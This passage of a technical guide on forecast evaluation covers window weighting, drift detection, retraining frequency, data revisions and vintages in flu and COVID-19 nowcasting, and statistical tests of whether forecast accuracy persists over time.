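If the analyst did know the date and size of the shift, the best weights would not decline gradually. Pesaran and colleagues show that every new observation should get one weight and every old observation a smaller one, with the new weight 1 + kd²/s² times the old. For 90 old observations and a shift of 0.5, that ratio is 23.5. The table compares the expected squared errors of these approaches for 10 new and 90 old observations, again with s = 1:

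| Method | No shift | d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| All data, equal weights | 0.010 | 0.042 | 0.213 | 0.820 |
| Best single window | 0.010 | 0.042 | 0.090 | 0.099 |
| Best weights | 0.010 | 0.034 | 0.072 | 0.091 |
| Average over windows of 5 to 100 | 0.018 | 0.038 | 0.141 | 0.511 |
| Exponential weights, γ = 0.95 | 0.026 | 0.040 | 0.115 | 0.382 |

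The last two methods need no information about the shift. Both beat the best single window when the shift is 0.2 and are much safer than weighting all the data equally. But they fail after a large, clean break. For a shift of 1, averaging has about five times the error of using only new data, because most of the windows include data from before the break.

Analysts rarely know the break date, so it is fairer to compare averaging forecasts across estimation windows with fitting a model only to data after an estimated break date. Pesaran and Pick simulated both methods for shifts of different sizes. Averaging had a lower squared error for shifts of up to 0.75 noise standard deviations, by 0.11 to 0.16 times the noise variance, but a higher one for a shift of 1 standard deviation. They also forecast weekly returns on stock index futures for 20 markets. Averaging had the lowest error overall,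 but many of the differences were not statistically significant, as expected when returns are nearly all noise.

Breaks were also hard to locate in real economic data. Pesaran and colleagues forecast output in nine industrial economies from 1994 to 2009, using the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Methods that relied on estimated break dates performed poorly. Exponential weights did well, and so did "robust" weights, which average the best weights for each possible break date.

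Exponential weights are also the best choice in theory if the mean takes a small random step every period. The forecaster can then update the estimate without storing any old data:

new estimate = old estimate + (1 − γ) × (latest outcome − old estimate)

Regression models with time-varying coefficients extend this idea. After each outcome, an algorithm called a Kalman filter moves the coefficients in the direction that would have reduced the latest forecast error. The forecaster has to supply or estimate the size of the random steps relative to the noise. For the simple mean, γ = 0.95 is right if a typical step is about 0.05 noise standard deviations, and γ = 0.98 is right if it is about 0.02.

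If the assumed steps are too small, the model adjusts slowly after a break. With γ = 0.95, 60 percent of the initial error remains after ten observations and 36 percent after twenty. Steps that are too large make the coefficients respond too much to noise. A forecaster can estimate the ratio from past data, but if the coefficients changed little in that period, the estimated steps will be small and the model will be slow to adjust to a later break.

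### Windows that shrink when the data change

Drift detectors keep a long window while the data look stable and shorten it when they don't. The best known is ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) introduced in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*. An analyst can apply it to the data or to a model's errors.

After each new value, ADWIN tries every way of splitting its window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁. If the averages of any two parts differ by more than a threshold, it drops the older data and checks again. For values between 0 and 1, the threshold is

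√( ln(4n/δ) / (2h) ), where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/h = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

The analyst sets δ, which limits the chance of a false alarm, but doesn't need to know when a break happened, how large it was, or how fast things usually change.

Because ADWIN is this cautious, it needs a lot of data. With δ = 0.05 and 10,000 values in each part of the window, it detects a difference of about 0.04 between the two averages. With 100 values in each part, the averages have to differ by 0.31. If the values record whether a forecast missed by more than some tolerance, the share of misses would have to rise from, say, 10 percent to 41 percent. Collecting those 200 values from weekly flu data would take almost four years. ADWIN is therefore much better suited to a stream of thousands of classified tweets per day than to a weekly official series.

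Its false-alarm guarantee also assumes independent values. If errors are persistent and seasonal, like those of Google Flu Trends, a detector might signal drift every winter and discard the previous winter's data, which would have been the most useful. Dividing each error by its usual size for the time of year would help, if there were enough past seasons to estimate that size.

Detectors that monitor forecast errors can't detect drift until the outcomes are known. *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) describes an alternative that monitors only the inputs. This is faster, but if the inputs are search counts, it can't show whether searches rose because more people were ill or for some other reason. The study also notes that every kind of detector has difficulty separating real drift from noise.

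Some detectors compare two windows of fixed length, so the user again has to choose a length. According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), large windows can miss rapid changes, and small ones can miss gradual changes. If a relationship weakens by 1 percent a week, for example, two neighbouring four-week windows differ by only about 4 percent.

### How often should a model be retrained?

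Refitting a regression to 100 weeks of data takes almost no time, so there is little reason not to do it weekly. But a retailer that forecasts millions of products has to pay for each round of training, and several recent studies have tested how much retraining is necessary.

In *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*, Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024) used large sets of monthly and daily series to compare full updates at every review with partial updates and no updates. In a full update, the analyst chooses the model's form again and re-estimates all its parameters. Partial updates, such as re-estimating some parameters but keeping the model's form, were about as accurate as full ones or better, and required much less computation. Results were similar for popular machine-learning methods.

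Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten global models, each trained on all the series in a dataset at once. One dataset contained 28,298 series of daily Walmart product sales, and the other contained weekly online sales of 15,053 products. The test covered one year, with forecasts up to 28 days or 13 weeks ahead. Retraining schedules ranged from weekly to never. Between retraining dates, each model's parameters stayed fixed, but it still made forecasts from new origins.

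For most models, the error of the central forecast rose by less than 5 percent even with no retraining for the whole year. On the Walmart data, the differences between schedules were not statistically significant. On the weekly data, retraining less often than every week improved accuracy. Forecasts of the range of likely sales worsened somewhat more, by up to 5 or 6 percent on the Walmart data.

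Retraining every month instead of every week often cut computing time by about 75 percent, and not retraining cut it by about 90 percent. For neural networks on the daily data, however, the reduction levelled off at about 50 percent. Zanotti estimated the computing cost for a retailer with 200,000 products and 5,000 stores, at $3.50 per hour. Switching from weekly retraining to none lowered it from about $750,000 to $250,000 with daily data, and from about $250,000 to $15,000 with weekly data.

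A second study, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025), added daily series from finance, industry and other fields. Central forecasts again lost less than 5 percent in accuracy without retraining. The forecast for a given day also changed less from one origin to the next, which helps a business that has already ordered stock. But two classical methods fitted to each series separately became steadily less accurate with less frequent retraining. A global model's parameters depend on thousands of series, so a change in any one series affects them less.

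These results don't carry over directly to social signals. Zanotti notes that demand in the two retail datasets was stable, and when nothing changes, an old model is as good as a new one. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the mean of a series takes a random step each week, and the model doesn't learn of these steps until the next refit. The table shows how much the delay adds to the average squared error, as a percentage of the noise variance:

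| Typical weekly step, in noise standard deviations | Refit every 4 weeks | Refit once a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.4% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 102% |

At the slower rate, yearly refitting adds about 3 percent to the root mean squared error, which is similar to the losses in the retail studies. If the series moves four times as fast, yearly refitting roughly doubles the squared error. An analyst can tell which case applies by comparing the errors of a few refitting schedules on past data. Zanotti also suggests retraining only when errors pass a threshold, which would save less money than a fixed monthly schedule but respond to a break sooner. The retail studies did not test this approach.

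### Choosing a window without hindsight

Window length is one more setting that an analyst can adjust until the results look good. Suppose five window lengths are equally useful, and each one's measured improvement over the baseline has a standard error of 4 percentage points. If the five results were independent, the best would look almost 5 points better than it really is. Results from overlapping windows are correlated, so the real exaggeration would be smaller, but not zero. The same applies to retraining schedules. Zanotti reports that the best interval for the Walmart data was three to four weeks, but that figure comes from the test scores, so a retailer should treat it as a starting point.

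The remedy is to choose the window again at each origin, using only the data available by then. Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations did this by setting aside the last 25 percent of the training data and requiring every window to contain at least 10 percent of it. With 200 weeks of training data, the steps are:

1. Set aside weeks 151 to 200.
2. For each possible starting week from 1 to 130, forecast weeks 151 to 200 one at a time, refitting before each forecast on all data since the starting week.
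3. Keep the starting week with the lowest average squared error.
4. Refit on all data from that week to week 200, and forecast week 201.
5. When week 201's outcome arrives, record the error and repeat the whole process from the next origin.

The analyst chooses the window for forecasting week 201 without using that week's outcome, so the recorded errors are out-of-sample even though the analyst tried 130 starting weeks.

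The length of the set-aside period also involves a trade-off. If a break happened in week 190, 40 of the 50 set-aside weeks come from before it, and the procedure will probably favour a window that is too long. Setting aside only the last ten weeks would avoid this, but with ten errors per candidate, the choice of window would depend largely on luck. An analyst with so little recent data may do better to average the forecasts from all the windows, which requires choosing only a minimum window length. Under any rule, analysts should also report the score for every fixed window they tried, so that readers can see whether the result depends on one of them. Some statistical tests of forecast accuracy also account for a search over windows.

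## Data that arrive late or are revised

A rolling test leaves out the weeks after each forecast origin, but it doesn't remove later corrections to earlier weeks. In a file downloaded today, the flu figure for the first week of January 2013 may include reports that clinics sent in February. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* used a file of this kind for its weekly flu nowcasts.

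The corrections can be large. Osthus, Daughton and Priedhorsky (2019), in *Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts*, found that the CDC had revised its first figures for flu-like illness by up to 25 percent in either direction. Reinhart, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators*, found that for signals built from medical insurance claims, the median gap between the first and final values is over 10 percent, and the reported values take about 30 days to come within 5 percent of the final ones.

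### Notation for vintages

Let y(t, v) be the value for period t as published at date v. All the values in one data vintage share the same v. The notation also covers delays. If the figure for week t takes two weeks to appear, y(t, t) and y(t, t+1) do not exist.

A table in Clements and Galvão's *Data Revisions and Real-Time Forecasting* (2019) shows how revisions changed the estimate of US real GDP for the third quarter of 2013. The first estimate was $15,790 billion, with growth of 0.70 percent over the preceding quarter. The next quarter's vintage had $15,839 billion and growth of 1.02 percent, and the annual revision of 2014 had $15,780 billion and growth of 1.11 percent. The annual revision lowered the level of GDP but raised its growth because statisticians lowered the preceding quarter's figure by even more.

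To see what revisions do to a forecast, suppose that cases in an outbreak double every week, from 100 to 200, 400 and 800. Each first release contains 80 percent of the cases, the figure published a week later contains 90 percent, and the next one is complete:

| Cases in | Published in week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Week 2 | | 160 | 180 | 200 | 200 |
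| Week 3 | | | 320 | 360 | 400 |
| Week 4 | | | | 640 | 800 |

In week 3, an analyst forecasts week 4 by multiplying the latest figure by b, the average ratio of each week's cases to the preceding week's. The result depends on which version of the data they use:

| Data used | b | Input | Forecast | Error against first release | Error against final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's file | 2.00 | 400 | 800 | 160 | 0 |
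| File as it stood in week 3 | 1.79 | 320 | 572 | 68 | 228 |
| First releases only | 2.00 | 320 | 640 | 0 | 160 |

With the file available in week 3, the analyst's forecast would have been 228 cases too low. A rolling test on today's file gives a perfect score against the final value because it uses the input of 400, which did not exist until week 5.

### Which version to train on, and which to use as input

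The input at the forecast origin must be the latest version available then, which was 320 in the example. The analyst has more freedom in choosing the training data. Most forecasters fit their model to the whole file as it stands at the origin. Koenig, Dolmas and Piger (2001), in *The Use and Abuse of “Real-Time” Data in Economic Forecasting*, argue against this, even though every number in the file was available at the time. The older rows have been revised many times and the newest hardly at all, so the model is fitted to a relationship between corrected figures and then applied to an uncorrected one. In the example, this lowers b from 2.00 to 1.79.

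They recommend training on inputs as they stood in each past period, so that an equation for growth in early 1990 uses employment figures as published in early 1990. They also recommend fitting to the first release of the outcome, even if the goal is to forecast the final value. If revisions are unpredictable, they only add noise to the fit. Suppose an equation fitted to first releases has an error variance of 1, and unpredictable revisions add 0.5. Fitting to final values raises the error variance to 1.5 and makes the standard errors of the coefficients about 22 percent larger.

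Koenig and colleagues tested this by forecasting each quarter's US GDP growth from monthly employment, industrial production and retail sales. Over the 32 quarters from 1990 to 1997, their approach had the smallest errors of those they compared and did at least as well as the Blue Chip consensus of professional forecasters. The same equation did poorly when they trained it in the conventional way.

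The advice about first releases depends on revisions being unpredictable. In the outbreak example, they are entirely predictable because every first release is 20 percent too low. An analyst with records of an earlier, similar outbreak could divide each week's final figure by the preceding week's first release and get a ratio of 2.5. Multiplying the input of 320 by this ratio gives the correct final value of 800.

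Economists call a revision "news" if it is unpredictable and "noise" if the first release helps to predict it. An analyst can distinguish them by regressing past revisions on first releases and checking whether the slope differs from zero. Clements and Galvão cite a comparison of 25 economic series in which revisions looked like news for nine and like noise for seven. Koenig's team narrowly failed to reject unpredictability for GDP revisions at the 5 percent level. Revisions to medical claims follow a regular pattern, so an equation that predicts the claims' final value directly may well do better.

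### Scoring against first releases or final values

Croushore (2026), in *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, says there is no right version of a figure to score forecasts against, because statisticians may keep revising it forever. Croushore lists six versions of US GDP that could be used, from the initial release to the latest vintage, and notes that researchers seldom check whether their results depend on the choice.

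One argument for judging forecasts against early releases is that households and businesses act on them. Another is that later revisions can change the definition of the outcome. A forecaster in 1994 was predicting GDP as statisticians then calculated it, with fixed price weights, and could not have known that they would change the method in 1996. Croushore therefore suggests using the last figure published before such a change. It includes most of the corrections but still measures what the forecaster was trying to predict.

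Final values are the better target if the forecast is meant to predict what happened. On July 16, 2020, San Antonio reported 4,810 COVID-19 cases that had occurred over the preceding two weeks but had been delayed by reporting problems. A forecast that correctly predicted the number of new infections would have scored badly against that day's first release. For a hospital planning its beds, the number of sick people matters more than the date their cases were reported.

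Even small revisions can change the score for some targets. In data published in May 2015, the 2014–15 flu season in the region around New York peaked in the week of January 25, at 5.22 percent of doctor visits. In the March 2018 version of the data, which Osthus and colleagues used for scoring, the peak was 5.25 percent in the week of December 21. A forecast that the season would peak in the week of January 25 would have been exactly right against the 2015 data but five weeks late against the 2018 data.

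The choice of data version often affects the size of the errors more than the ranking of the methods. Koenig and colleagues found smaller errors when they measured forecasts against early releases, but the ranking of the methods did not change. A study of German GDP, *Should forecasters use real-time data to evaluate leading indicator models for GDP prediction?*, also found little effect on the relative performance of its models. However, final data could understate the value of business surveys when combined with other indicators.

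Faust, Rogers and Wright (2001), in *Exchange Rate Forecasting*, repeated a well-known 1995 test of exchange-rate models on dozens of data vintages. Evidence that the models could forecast the German mark and the yen over long horizons appeared only in vintages from a two-year period around the one used in the original study. Revisions eventually removed about a third of the main model's advantage over a random walk. The models also forecast consistently better with original releases than with fully revised data, so testing on final data does not always make a forecast look better.

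Before running the test, the analyst should choose which version of the data to score the forecasts against, and should also report the result for at least one other version. This matters most for short tests. *Forecasting with a real time data set for macroeconomists* reports that measures of accuracy can depend on the version used when they cover only five years of quarterly data, or 20 forecasts.

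### Google Flu Trends against the data available at the time

Most studies of Google Flu Trends compared its estimates with final official figures, which health officials did not yet have when the estimates came out. Kandula and Shaman used an archive of the CDC's first releases to measure the errors in those releases too. They scored both the Google estimates and the first releases against the official figures as of May 2018, nationally and in ten regions.

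Excluding the 2012–13 season, the mean squared error was 0.364 for Flu Trends and 0.143 for the first releases. Taking the square root of each, Flu Trends' typical error was about 1.6 times as large. In 2012–13, the mean squared error rose to 5.847 for Flu Trends but was 0.175 for the first releases, about the same as in other seasons. Allowing for revisions therefore does little to make the uncorrected Flu Trends estimates look better.

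But Flu Trends was available at least a week earlier than the first releases, so it is fairer to compare it with a forecast from the official data that already existed. The table shows mean squared errors, again without 2012–13. Region 9 includes California, and the first row covers one more season than the others:

| Estimate | All areas | National | Region 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official release, a week later | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.68 |
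| Flu Trends, uncorrected | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Forecast from official data alone | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Flu Trends, corrected with official data | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.31 |

Uncorrected Flu Trends estimates were less accurate than a forecast that used no search data, even in Flu Trends' better seasons. The corrected estimates had a squared error 29 percent lower than that forecast's.

Kandula and Shaman also say that the corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's first releases. That claim appears to rest on a mislabelled column. In this comparison, they give an error of 0.30 for official data, which matches the error of their one-week-ahead forecasts. The first releases had an error of 0.14. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the first releases only in Region 9, where the first releases were unusually poor.

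Adding the corrected estimates also lowered the squared error of forecasts by 25 percent two weeks ahead and by 19 percent four weeks ahead, with 2012–13 included. Forecasts improved nationally and in eight of the ten regions.

The replay only approximated the data a forecaster would have had at the time. For earlier seasons, the researchers trained on figures as they stood in 2018. This probably matters little, since most flu figures change by less than 2.5 percent once they are 40 weeks old. For the current season, they used only first releases, although a forecaster would have had revised figures for all but the latest weeks. This made the task slightly harder than it really was. Neither choice is likely to change the conclusion that Flu Trends worked better as a supplement to official data than as a substitute.

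### Search, survey and claims data for COVID-19

McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, designed their test around vintages. They forecast COVID-19 case rates 7 to 21 days ahead in 306 US hospital regions, from June to December 2020. Their basic model used only the current case rate and the rates one and two weeks earlier, and they refitted it daily on a 21-day rolling window. They then added one of five signals: three based on medical claims, one on a survey that asked Facebook users about illness in their community, and one on Google searches for loss of smell or taste.

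The score rewarded narrow ranges that contained the outcome. Compared with a baseline that repeated the latest case rate, the best models improved the score by about 20 percent at short horizons and about 10 percent at 21 days. Part of this improvement came from the basic model, so the signals added less. McDonald and colleagues call the gains from the signals consistent but modest. These gains essentially disappeared when the researchers replaced the signals with random noise, so they are unlikely to have come just from giving the model more inputs.

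The signals helped most when cases were flat or falling. When cases were rising, and a warning would have been most valuable, two of the claims signals often made forecasts worse, and only the model with Google searches beat the basic model on average.

However, the Google signal was the one input that McDonald's team could not test properly. Google began publishing it in September 2020, with a delay of at least a week, so the team used the final values and assumed no delay. This may explain some of the signal's advantage, because an extra week of data is especially valuable when cases are rising fast. The team defends the assumption by arguing that Google could have published the data sooner. The result is therefore evidence of how much search data could help, rather than how much they would have helped in 2020.

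Osthus and colleagues found a different pattern for flu. Adding estimates from Google searches to a strong flu model raised its average score from 0.368 to 0.402, out of a possible 1. Perfect knowledge of the current week would have raised it to 0.442. But the search-based estimates made short-term forecasts worse in December and early January, when flu tends to rise rapidly. Flu and COVID-19 differ in many ways, but the contrast is another reason for caution about the Google result.

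McDonald's team also repeated their analysis with finalised data. Scores improved by up to 10 percent, about as much as the best model's advantage over the baseline at 21 days. The ranking of the signals also changed. One claims signal for COVID-like symptoms was among the best with final data but added almost nothing with the data available at the time, because its early values were unreliable. A health department that relied on the final data could have chosen the wrong signal.

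### Archives of old vintages

Researchers can test a forecasting method on the data available at the time only if somebody has kept the old figures. *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2001) describes a collection of quarterly snapshots of the main US economic series. The snapshots go back to 1965, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia maintains the collection.

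For epidemics, the main archive comes from Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University. Its COVID-19 database opened in April 2020 and had more than 170 signals from 12 sources by late 2021. Every value has two dates, one for when the events happened and one for when Delphi published the figure, so a user can request the data as they stood on a past date such as September 28, 2020. Delphi also copies figures from outside sources regularly, because many sources keep no convenient record of their revisions.

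Archives also make early, incomplete figures more useful. Health agencies often hold data back until they are reasonably stable. For example, US statistics on deaths from pneumonia, flu and COVID-19 appear only once a jurisdiction has reported at least 20 percent of the expected deaths. In *Epidemic tracking and forecasting*, Rosenfeld and Tibshirani (2021) argue that even very incomplete figures can help forecasters who have enough earlier versions of the data to learn how early values relate to final ones.

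### What to do without an archive

An analyst can easily imitate a two-week publication delay by removing the latest two weeks of data at each forecast origin. Repeating the COVID-19 study's test with the Google signal delayed by one week would show how much of the signal's advantage in rising periods depended on having the data immediately.

Revisions are harder to reconstruct, but an analyst can estimate their typical size from a similar series with archived releases. If first releases of that series are usually off by about 10 percent, the analyst can multiply the newest inputs by random factors that typically differ from 1 by that much, and repeat the test several hundred times. A method that beats the baseline only with the unaltered inputs probably depends on corrections that came later. This check doesn't account for revisions that usually go in the same direction, unless the analyst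 builds that pattern into the factors.

Nobody can recover the random sample of Google Trends data that a forecaster would have received in 2015. The analyst can instead download the same history on several days and run the complete test on each copy. Suppose the improvement over the baseline is 8, 3, 11, −1 and 6 percent in five copies. The average is 5.4 percent, but a forecaster who had only one copy could have done worse than the baseline. Averaging the five copies before running the test would hide this risk, because the averaged data would be less noisy than the single copy a forecaster would have had. Repeated downloads also can't undo changes Google has since made to how it processes the data.

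The lasting solution is to archive the official figures each week, along with dated downloads of the signal. After a year, the analyst has 52 forecast origins, each with the data as they stood at that time.

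## Statistical tests of whether accuracy has lasted

A rolling test produces two columns of errors, one for the method and one for the baseline. Even if the two are equally accurate, one will come out ahead by luck, so the analyst needs to know how large a lead chance could produce. All the tests in this section start from the loss difference for each period t:

d_t = baseline's loss − method's loss

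The loss is usually the squared or absolute error. A positive d means that the method did better in that period.

Diebold and Mariano introduced the most widely used test in 1995. Its null hypothesis is that the loss difference averages zero in the long run, and its statistic is

t = d̄ / (s / √n)

where d̄ is the average of the n differences and s is their standard deviation. A value beyond about ±1.96 rejects the null at the 5 percent level. If the differences are autocorrelated, s has to be larger. When half of each week's difference carries over to the next, for example, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1.5/0.5), or 1.7.

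Suppose a method beats its baseline by an average of 0.3 in the first 50 weeks of a test and loses to it by 0.1 in the next 50. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each half and no autocorrelation:

| Weeks | Average d | t |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 0.3 | 4.2 |
| 51–100 | −0.1 | −1.4 |
| 1–100 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

The method was much better than the baseline for a year and then lost its advantage. An analyst who looks only at the last row would conclude instead that the method might be slightly better.

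### Testing whether the better method is predictable

A forecaster choosing a method for next month cares less about the past average than about which method will do better next. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, therefore test a stricter null hypothesis, that nothing known at the forecast origin predicts the next loss difference. In effect, the analyst fits

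d_{t+1} = a + b × z_t + error

where z_t is something known at time t, such as the method's recent record, and tests whether a and b are both zero. The statistic combines the two coefficients, and its 5 percent critical value is 5.99. If the test rejects because of a, one method is better on average. If it rejects because of b, the better method depends on conditions that the forecaster can observe.

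The choice of z strongly affects the t-statistic. In the 100-week example, the slope on last week's difference would typically have a t-statistic of only about 1.3, because a single week's difference is so noisy. The slope on the average difference over the preceding ten weeks would typically have a t-statistic of about 2.6.

Giacomini and White also treat estimation error as part of the method, so the same equation fitted on 4 weeks of data and on 32 weeks counts as two methods. This suits a forecaster who has to use the fitted coefficients, including any error in them.

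*Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* objects that the null hypothesis cannot be true when the analyst refits on a rolling window. A little algebra shows why it is so demanding. If the forecasts are f₁ and f₂ and the true expected outcome is μ, the expected difference in squared error is

(f₁ − μ)² − (f₂ − μ)² = (f₁ − f₂)(f₁ + f₂ − 2μ)

This is zero only if the forecasts are identical or μ lies exactly halfway between them, and the null hypothesis requires it to be zero at every origin. A rejection is therefore not very informative by itself. The size of b is more informative, as is whether choosing methods by the fitted equation lowers the error on later data.

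### Following relative accuracy over time

Giacomini and Rossi, in *Forecast Comparisons in Unstable Environments*, propose a fluctuation test, which calculates the average difference in a moving window of m periods:

F_t = (sum of d over the m periods around t) / (σ√m)

Here σ is the standard deviation of d over the whole test, adjusted for autocorrelation. The null hypothesis is that the two methods are equally accurate at every point in time. The analyst plots F and rejects the null if the line crosses a boundary. Because F could cross at many points, the boundaries are wider than ±1.96. They are about ±3.0 when each window covers 30 percent of the test.

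In the 100-week example, σ is 0.54. A 30-week window in the first half gives an F of about 0.3 × √30 / 0.54, or 3.05. The highest F among the overlapping windows will usually be somewhat larger, so the test would reject more often than not. In the second half, F is about −1.0. The plot therefore shows that the method once had an advantage and roughly when it ended.

A related test checks for a single reversal. It splits the differences at every possible date, measures how far the averages on both sides are from zero, and keeps the largest result. Splitting the example at week 50 gives 4.24² + 1.41², or about 20. The 5 percent critical value is about 9.8 when the analyst searches for the date, and would be 6.0 if they had fixed it in advance.

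*Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021) compares two forecasts of the monthly exchange rate between the pound and the dollar. A model based on the gap between British and American interest rates had a mean squared error of 0.0249, and a forecast of no change had 0.0245. The difference is not significant in standard tests. The fluctuation test shows that the interest-rate model did better in the mid-1980s but not afterwards.

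Errors of opposite sign can cancel in the same way. Forecasts of US inflation by the Federal Reserve and by a panel of professional forecasters were too low in the 1970s and then too high for many years. A standard test for bias gives p-values of about 0.8 for both, which is no evidence of bias. Repeating the test in moving windows, with a suitably higher critical value, rejects the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased.

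Rossi warns against testing for a structural break in the forecasting equation instead. Suppose y = x + noise, and the method uses x while the baseline ignores it. The method's advantage in squared error is then the variance of x. If that variance falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the method loses four fifths of its advantage even though the equation hasn't changed. This could easily happen to a flu forecast in a run of mild winters.

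Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, point out that the fluctuation test loses power when the analyst allows for autocorrelation, because a lasting shift in d looks like autocorrelation. In the example, a standard correction covering ten weeks would raise σ by about half and lower F from 3.05 to about 2, well inside the boundary. Martins and Perron recommend ordinary tests for a change in the average of d. These tests are better at detecting a change in the advantage, but they would miss an advantage that stayed constant, so the analyst still needs the Diebold–Mariano test.

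### Comparing later errors with the original fit

Giacomini and Rossi also developed a test for forecast breakdown, which needs no baseline. For each forecast, the analyst calculates the surprise loss:

surprise loss = loss on the new forecast − average loss in the fitting window

The null hypothesis is that surprise losses average zero, meaning that the method forecasts as well as its fit suggested. The test statistic is the average surprise loss divided by its standard error, and a large positive value indicates a forecast breakdown.

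Some loss of accuracy on new data is normal. An equation with k coefficients fitted to m observations also fits some of their noise, so its squared error is higher on new data than on those observations by about 2k/m times the noise variance, even if nothing changes. With five coefficients and 100 observations, the increase is about 10 percent of the noise variance, and the analyst should subtract it before concluding that anything has changed.

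The test also needs a lot of data because squared errors vary widely. Their standard deviation is about 1.4 times their average if the errors are normally distributed, so a 30 percent rise in squared error over 50 weeks gives a t-statistic of only about 1.2. A breakdown doesn't necessarily make a method useless, since a difficult winter may raise the baseline's error by even more.

### Searching for a favourable split

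Every out-of-sample test needs a date that separates the first fit from the first forecast. An analyst who tries several dates and reports the best one will too often reject the null hypothesis that the methods are equally good. Hansen and Timmermann showed that this can badly distort standard tests, especially when some dates leave only a short test period. They propose comparing the smallest p-value across all the dates with the smallest p-values that the same search produces when the null hypothesis is true.

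Rossi and Inoue proposed a similar solution for the length of the training window. The analyst runs the test for many lengths, takes the largest or the average statistic, and compares it with critical values calculated for that summary. The average is also useful for readers because one lucky window length can't make it large by itself.

*Forecast evaluation tests: a new approach* avoids having to choose where to split the sample by using the losses from all of it. It also separates evaluating past accuracy from selecting a method for the future, since the method with the best average accuracy over a long period may have been less accurate than another for the last several years.

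### When the baseline is part of the method

Many methods consist of the baseline plus a signal. The baseline is then "nested" in the method, because setting the signal's coefficient to zero turns the method into the baseline. If the signal is useless and both equations use the true coefficients, the two forecasts are identical. Every d is then zero, as is the standard deviation of d, and the usual theory behind the t-statistic no longer applies.

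Estimating the coefficient on a useless signal adds noise to the forecasts. With m training observations, this raises the expected squared error by roughly 1/m of the noise variance, or 2 percent for 50 observations. A useless signal therefore tends to make the method look slightly worse than the baseline. The usual cut-off of 1.96 doesn't allow for this, so tests that use it miss too many useful signals.

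One solution is to simulate the critical values. The analyst generates thousands of artificial time series in which the signal has no effect, runs the full test on each, and records how large the statistic gets by chance.

A signal can be significant in tests of this kind even though it made the forecasts worse. They test whether the true coefficient is zero, and if it is small but real, the error from estimating it may outweigh the improvement from including the signal. Rossi describes this as the difference between accuracy in population and in finite samples. Forecasters should mostly care about accuracy with the available data, although a scientist may want to know whether the signal carries any information at all.

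### Testing again as new data arrive

Repeating a test whenever new data arrive raises the chance of a false rejection. Suppose two methods are equally accurate, and an analyst applies a test at the 5 percent level to all the data so far, at equally spaced intervals. The chance of rejecting equal accuracy at least once is about 14 percent after five tests and 25 percent after twenty, and a false rejection is practically certain if testing continues indefinitely.

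Testing repeatedly and stopping as soon as the result is favourable has the same effect as choosing the end date by hindsight. The analyst can avoid this by fixing a single date for the test or by using a stricter cut-off. For five planned tests, a cut-off of about 2.41 instead of 1.96 keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5 percent.

The fluctuation test doesn't solve this problem, because its boundaries are calculated for a test period that has already ended. *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2007) presents a separate sequential test for real-time monitoring, which checks each new result for departures from the relative accuracy seen in the historical sample. Any such test is slower to detect a real change because it has to correct for repeated looks at the data.

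### Re-testing predictors of the stock market

Out-of-sample tests on extended data are best known for their use on the equity premium, which is the return on the stock market minus the return on a safe short-term investment. Economists have proposed dozens of variables to predict it, such as the ratio of dividends to share prices. These variables are used to forecast the market as a whole, whereas the predictors whose returns shrank after publication compare stocks with one another.

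Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested the leading candidates on data up to 2005, some of which began in 1872. Their baseline was the average premium up to the forecast origin. For each predictor, they refitted a regression every year on an expanding window, starting the forecasts 20 years after the data began. They measured accuracy by

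out-of-sample R² = 1 − (method's mean squared error / baseline's mean squared error)

with a small adjustment for the number of coefficients. A negative value means that the baseline was better.

Of 16 predictors tested one at a time, only four were still significant in-sample at the 10 percent level. Only one of those, the share of new corporate financing that companies raise by issuing stock, was also significant out-of-sample. The table shows these four and two other well-known predictors, with R² in percent:

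| Predictor | In-sample, all years | Out-of-sample, all forecasts | Out-of-sample, 1976–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends / price | 0.49 | −2.06 | −15.14 |
| Earnings / price | 1.08 | −1.78 | −5.98 |
| Book value / market value | 3.20 | −1.72 | −29.31 |
| Investment / capital | 6.63 | −1.77 | −18.02 |
| Net share issuance | 8.15 | −5.07 | −8.63 |
| Equity share of new financing | 9.15 | 2.04 | −15.33 |

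A regression that used nearly all the predictors together had a high in-sample R² of 13.81 percent, but its forecasts were much worse than the baseline's, with a root mean squared error 5.97 percentage points a year higher.

Leaking future data into forecasts can greatly inflate their measured accuracy. Welch and Goyal tested another predictor, built from consumption, wealth and income. Its out-of-sample R² was 16.78 percent when they estimated its coefficients on the full sample, as its inventors had, but −4.33 percent when they used only the data available at each forecast origin.

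### A plot of cumulative error differences

Welch and Goyal present their results mainly as plots. For each predictor, they add up the squared-error differences from the first forecast onward:

C_t = d_1 + d_2 + … + d_t

The line rises when the predictor beats the baseline and falls when the baseline does better. In the 100-week example, it would rise to 15 at week 50 and then fall to 10.

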